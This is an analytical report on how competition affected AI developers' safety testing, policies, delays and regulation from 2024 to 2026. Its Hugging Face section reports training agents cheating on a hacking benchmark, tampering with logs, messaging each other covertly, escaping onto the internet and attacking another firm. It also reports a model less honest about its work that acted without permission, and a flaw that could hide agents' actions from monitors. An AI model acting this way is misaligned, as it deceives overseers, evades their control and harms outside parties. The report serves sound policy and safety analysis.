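A developer can save time most easily where customers cannot see, for instance by spending less time testing a model. Since 2024, leaks, investigations and the companies' own reports have revealed some of these decisions. Developers have cut back on safety in some cases and held back a model in others, but not necessarily because of competition. A company can skip a test through carelessness or delay a model because customers would dislike it.

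### Short tests and late reports

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so the company could launch it in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to present its model before Google's event, although the safety team might not have had longer even without that competition.

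The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months in the past. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations may be true. A program can test a model on thousands of questions overnight, so a short test is not necessarily a poor one. But one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation speeds up tests people have already thought of, but it helps much less with finding dangers nobody has thought to look for.

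When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card because it did not consider it a frontier model.

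Haste could explain the two late cards, since a company in a hurry might release a model first and write the report afterwards. It explains the missing card less well, because OpenAI had decided that GPT-4.1 did not need one, and more time would not have changed that.

### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

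These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk to competitors, on the reasoning that once one unprotected model exists, a second may add little danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains how this reasoning can go wrong and raise the total risk.

A company cannot easily measure a rival's model or safeguards from outside. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 90% of attacks. A company that overestimates this figure will leave its own safeguards alone, but a company that estimates 80% may lower its safeguards nearly to that level. Other companies can then cite the weaker safeguards as a reason to lower theirs. Overestimates do not cancel out underestimates, because the clause only permits companies to weaken their protection.

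Another problem is that some harms grow with the number of users. GovAI's examples are bad health advice and help with suicide. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. A careful company has 500 million users and its model harms one in a million, or 500 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to the careless one's level, its model will harm 5,000 people, and the total for both companies will rise from 600 to 5,100. The careless model doesn't make the careful company's users any safer, so its existence is no reason to expose them to more danger.

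GovAI also warns that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's lapse led many others to lower their safeguards at the same time, or they could decline gradually through small steps that each seem harmless. The clauses that permit companies to lower their safeguards explicitly mention competitors, so competition is clearly the motive. They show that the companies expected to come under pressure, but not that any has lowered its safeguards in response.

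### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar policies. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. At level 3, a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use a biological weapon. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to find a temporary solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. The policy also committed Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

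Anthropic did not keep every part of its original 2023 policy. It had promised to define level 4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it trained a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed tests for those warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Competition may have contributed, but Anthropic may also have promised more than anyone knew how to do.

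Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause had depended mainly on the state of Anthropic's own safeguards, but now it also depends on how far behind its competitors are.

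Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would be unable to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race gives this argument some support, since one team's promise hardly reduces the risk when there are five teams. But Anthropic had made the promise partly to influence its rivals. TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* describes Amodei's hope that the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. Rivals who saw Anthropic drop the promise under competitive pressure have less reason to believe its next one. The new condition will also rarely apply, because a new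 model takes the lead about every seven weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had seen some of the behaviour that led to the July 2026 break-in weeks before it happened. In May, agents in training started leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they could use without internet access. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet use.

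On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed some of the holes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were online again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help with their tasks. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which says the company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

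Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then worked for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly.

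OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four kinds of behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. The test also encouraged persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because many agents already had the answer they needed. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it.

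OpenAI does not list haste among its four causes, and METR's investigators aimed to understand the agents, not the company's deadlines. Haste may still have played a part. According to OpenAI's own timeline, it restarted the tests two days after taking Artifactory offline, when the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. They may have felt pressure to resume testing, or thought the problem was solved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

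A different detail suggests that commercial priorities mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards it uses for customers' agents would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A model that refused to hack would have spoiled that test, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have. OpenAI was therefore watching its customers' agents more closely than its own, even though its own had fewer restrictions.

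Its competitors had similar accidents, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic checked 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company, which Meta blamed on a mistake in setting up a security test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

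Four rivals might make similar mistakes because they are all rushing, or because none of them expected agents to behave this way. Google's late disclosure points to a separate problem with relying on customers to punish unsafe companies, since a company has more reason to keep an accident quiet when it expects to lose more business over it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, but the delay cannot have been much longer than six weeks, because the model came out on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in.

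A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training got around a weak internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and OpenAI did not halt the run for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

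OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences during the pause and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape onto the internet. The company then repaired these flaws.

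OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training, while each day of waiting helped its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether this pressure affected its judgement. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

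On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it met obstacles. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

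The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often introduced products for programmers, customers it and Anthropic compete for. Giving up a new flagship that week must have been unwelcome, but the setback was limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and promised more models soon, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

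Customers would also have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, so competition may have been a reason to withhold the model. The case is good evidence that a developer will give up a launch over product safety, but weaker evidence that it would do so to protect outsiders from a danger its customers wouldn't notice.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because Amodei feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI started that race about three months later by launching ChatGPT. TIME estimates that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

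In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was about to complete a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch for testing, a decision he later called "painful". After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The episode shows that the company would accept a short delay under pressure, but not what it would have done if the tests had confirmed the staff's concerns.

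After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that no company supporting Amodei's call for pacing had yet named a model it would delay as a result.

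On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. If progress is still unsatisfactory in January, Anthropic will wait longer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

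While its next model is delayed, Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they will join dozens of engineers who had already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. But UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

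Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model is modest compared with how much the company has sped up. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a new generation used to take 52 weeks and now takes 26, a six-week delay makes it 32, which is still more than 60% faster than before. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions are fair, since a delay can set a company back against its competitors even when its progress is much faster than it was.

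Anthropic held back a model nine months after giving up its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so it did not need that commitment to make the decision. But it chose when to hold the model back and for how long, whereas the old policy was supposed to apply even when a pause was inconvenient.

### What rivals released meanwhile

The table shows what competitors did while OpenAI or Anthropic held back.

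| Company and decision | Length of delay | Released by a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022 | Several months | ChatGPT, about three months later |
| OpenAI postpones its open-weight model for safety tests, July 2025 | Under four weeks | Moonshot's Kimi K2, on the day of the announcement |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | 11 days | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the pause ended |
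| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Replacement arrived in mid-November | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |
| Anthropic postpones training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

OpenAI's 2025 delay in releasing a model's weights is a rare case in which a company held back even though a rival had just released a similar product. Altman explained that nobody could recall the weights once they were released, according to *Techcrunch*, Liberal.gr's Greek account of TechCrunch's report.

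Google did not slow its releases in the autumn of 2026, although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon replaced Argon, which was less than two months old. Neon ranked first on an independent firm's coding index and third on that firm's general index.

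The dates do not prove that Google exploited its rivals' caution, though it looks that way. A model takes months to build, so Google must have started work on Argon long before OpenAI's 11-day pause. Neon came out 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay. Google might have released the same models on the same dates if nobody had paused. The better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than planned and Google has had time to respond.

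Google also advertised Neon's restraint. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that in Google's own tests, the model went beyond its instructions only 0.09% of the time and had a 99.2% pass rate for honesty. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra lacking in both restraint and honesty. Google may have measured these qualities even without OpenAI's findings, and nobody outside Google had verified its figures at the launch. But the figures suggest that developers now compete on at least the kinds of safety that customers want.

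### Other reasons for holding back

Martin thinks the leading companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where none wants to slow down alone (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations). This fits their public statements, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down alone since then, if only for days or weeks. A short delay may do a company so little harm that it will accept one without any assurance from its rivals.

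Fear of regulation could explain why so much of this restraint came after July 2026, when the break-ins drew politicians' attention. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also said it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry. A company that expects new laws has a reason to show it can control itself, either to avoid them or to influence what they require. But developers also learned more from the break-ins about how dangerous their agents were, so they might have become more careful even if no politician had noticed. And fear of American AI laws can hardly explain Anthropic's decision in 2022, before ChatGPT had brought AI to most legislators' attention.

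Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The decisions of 2022 and 2025 support his claim, but the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy count against it.

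Preparing to sell shares could make a company either less or more cautious about safety. Investors want growth, and AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay, so both companies had a financial reason to keep quiet about slowing down. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. But another break-in just before a sale could have been very costly. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its listing, when it already had the investors' money. That timing fits a company that feared investors' reaction better than one that hoped to impress them, although its shares rose 15.9% that day.

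## What laws and voluntary agreements have changed so far

Anthropic decided for itself when to delay its next model and for how long. Binding rules take away some of that choice. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed such rules for frontier developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider. The table's details on California's law, SB 53, come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial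 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models in the EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; with systemic risk, also safety testing, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
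| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | A public safety framework (large developers only), a report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
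| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None has adopted Amodei's proposal to make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

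The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so a 3% fine would cost it about $2 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. If California caught one violation in four, the fine alone would deter only violations worth less than $250,000 to the company, and releasing a flagship model a day early could be worth far more. However, the state can fine each violation separately, and a company that loses a case may also lose customers.

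### California's frameworks

SB 53 leaves most decisions about safety to the companies, because they know more about their models than officials do. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors explain that legislators may write bad policies into law if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and government bodies check the companies' claims. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

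Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required them to, so these documents are weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law did add a penalty for failing to publish a framework or for making materially false claims about compliance. It also seems to have led to at least one new document, a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with it.

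Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its own policy. The law holds companies accountable for breaking their current promises but allows them to replace those promises with weaker ones. Anthropic could have rewritten its California framework too, because a large developer only has to report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

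Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that wants stronger rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. California's attorney general has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The paper quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The American Enterprise Institute views the law more favourably, and considers compulsory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

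An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further. It required third-party audits, which its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left out of SB 53 after Newsom vetoed the first bill. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* (2025). Critics had called that requirement technically impossible and a barrier to open-source development. Winshell attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

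### Which accidents California hears about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

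It is unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face qualifies as a reportable incident. It injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, which might count as deceiving their developer. If it does not, a company whose agents escaped its control by the hundreds and broke into another firm could have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state. Large developers must also send the office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so officials might learn of such an accident from that.

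The public cannot yet see how much companies have reported. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and in early 2026 the office had published only contact details while it prepared an official reporting system. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

As of early December, no fine under SB 53 appears to be public. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in shows that the state will act after a serious accident. But a state can also sue under older laws against hacking and unfair business practices, so the lawsuit is evidence of SB 53's effect only to the extent that it relies on a duty SB 53 created or on information disclosed because of it.

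### The Commission's questions

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found officials very cooperative before August. He says they now expect companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, or to comply in another way. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

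*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that Brussels contacted more than thirty companies under the AI Act. Some questions were about safety and others about copyright. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, so even a request for information puts some pressure on them.

After the summer's break-ins, officials wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again on 6 November with more specific questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that they asked how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and how each company had changed its precautions. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

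The best evidence that the Act has changed what companies tell officials is a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give Brussels the whole picture and it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

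Virkkunen thinks companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty cannot help with an accident the developer has not noticed, unless it also gives the developer a reason to look. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching old test runs, but only after OpenAI's accident had become public, so OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted the search more than European law did.

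Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a fine.

### Whether the Act covers tests

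The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on when in a model's development the AI Act starts to apply. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts that this broad reading will lead to a legal fight. The Commission could also treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment rather than as product faults, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks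 that arise from developing them.

Under the companies' narrower reading, the EU's strongest powers would begin only after the stage when a developer tests a model and uses it internally, which may be the most dangerous one. The official's reading is also limited, because it lets the Commission act after an escape but not against the careless test that made the escape likely.

Even with clear legal authority, regulators would still need a way to check what companies claim. In an open letter to European leaders, three campaign groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asks the EU to learn to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

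### Before and after

The EU's duties and SB 53 already applied when the summer's break-ins happened, so the laws did not prevent every serious accident, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. The AI Office could not impose fines until August, so July was too early to test whether the threat of fines makes companies careful.

Model cards would make a better test because their publication dates are public. In 2025, some came late or not at all. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. A researcher could compare delays before and after that date, for companies the law covers and for those below its thresholds.

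Suppose the average delay fell from 20 days to 2 at covered companies and from 20 days to 12 at the others. Since the others improved by 8 days without any duty, we could attribute about 10 days of the 18-day improvement at covered companies to the law. That estimate could be too low if smaller companies copied the large ones, or too high if customers started demanding cards from large suppliers at about the same time.

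Without a comparison of this kind, it is unclear whether SB 53 has affected disclosure. Fines take time. France's privacy regulator fined Google €50 million about eight months after the GDPR took effect, and the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for only four months. New York's law has not taken effect, so it can have influenced companies only through their preparations for it.

### What the Accord audits

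Signatories of the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence promise to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. They also promise to bring in an independent auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

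According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's safeguards work as intended without asking whether it has enough of them. For example, an audit before the Hugging Face break-in might have found that OpenAI's lighter monitoring of its own agents was working as designed.

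The Accord also leaves much to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not name a common auditor or set a standard way to test models. The auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. The signatories will meet to develop shared standards, which could make the audits more demanding or no stricter than the least careful company will accept.

The Accord may still matter for Meta and SpaceXAI, which have poorer safety records than Anthropic and OpenAI and have now promised to let outsiders check their controls. After ten weeks it is too early to tell whether they will do so properly. The Accord is less likely to affect the pace of development, because its text sets no limit on speed and the race continues as before in Gan's model.

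In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the later Accord as a move away from government scrutiny and towards what Trump called "self-policing". The Accord does allow that it "may make sense" to turn its promises into law later.

### How companies kept earlier promises

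In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so a zero for disclosure does not prove that the weights were easy to steal.

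In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the deadline. The French developer Mistral did not publish one, and xAI published a draft but missed its own deadline for the final version. The companies also promised to be open about safety, but two of them, Google and xAI, released models in 2025 and published the model cards late.

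Companies seem to have done best at keeping promises to publish a document, where anyone could see if it was missing. Most of the Accord's promises concern work inside the company, so outsiders will find it harder to notice a broken one. SB 53 has an advantage here, despite its small fines, because it made the published framework promised in Seoul a legal requirement and added protection for employees who report dangers.

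### Delay in Europe

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. One of the postponed duties is that, before using a high-risk system, certain organisations must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. According to Uuk, the Commission is still consulting on the form they will have to fill in.

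The delay mainly affects people whom an AI system might treat unfairly, and it did not change when the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The same revision added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It protects people who may never have used the software.

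### Washington and the states

In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree over who may regulate AI. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that discouraged state AI laws in favour of a uniform national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

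Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees because the law's verification is weak. Their disagreement would matter less if a federal law set only a minimum, since states could then add their own audits. If a federal law modeled on SB 53 replaced state laws, the whole country would have the same gaps, and states couldn't fill them.

The November 2026 elections made such a replacement much less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and their proposals mostly treat federal rules as a minimum, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when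 an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person.

Passing a strong law will still be hard. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI down, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If every Democrat agreed, overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding safety rules, would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft, could attract that much support. Congress could also attach provisions to spending bills that a president would find hard to veto.

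Congress can investigate without passing a law. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to notify them of safety incidents within 48 hours of detection. When Democrats take control of the committees in January 2027, they will be able to issue subpoenas, which need neither 60 votes in the Senate nor the president's signature.

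## What other industries show

AI laws are too recent to show whether regulation or competition makes an industry safer. Economists have studied the question for decades in other industries, where they can count deaths, accidents and failed inspections. Their results seem to conflict, because competition saved lives in some markets and encouraged cheating in others.

One possible explanation is that competition improves safety when someone measures it, when poor safety would hurt the buyer and when sellers are not competing on price, and reduces safety when buyers want a lenient seller and other people bear the harm. Evidence from car inspection, hospitals, airlines, medicines and aircraft certification can test this explanation.

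### Drivers who want to pass

New York State requires car owners to have their emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the tests. The state sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more from repairs than from tests, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year. A garage therefore has a reason to pass a car that should fail, which pleases the owner but exposes other people to the pollution.

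*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival led a station to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars it should have failed. Over the four years, this adds up to about 39,000 extra passes. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

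Stations do not choose their locations at random, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency. But they found several patterns that are hard to explain without it. Stations that test only the vehicles of their own city government, university or power company have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were other stations nearby. Nearby stations also did not make testing more lenient for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around.

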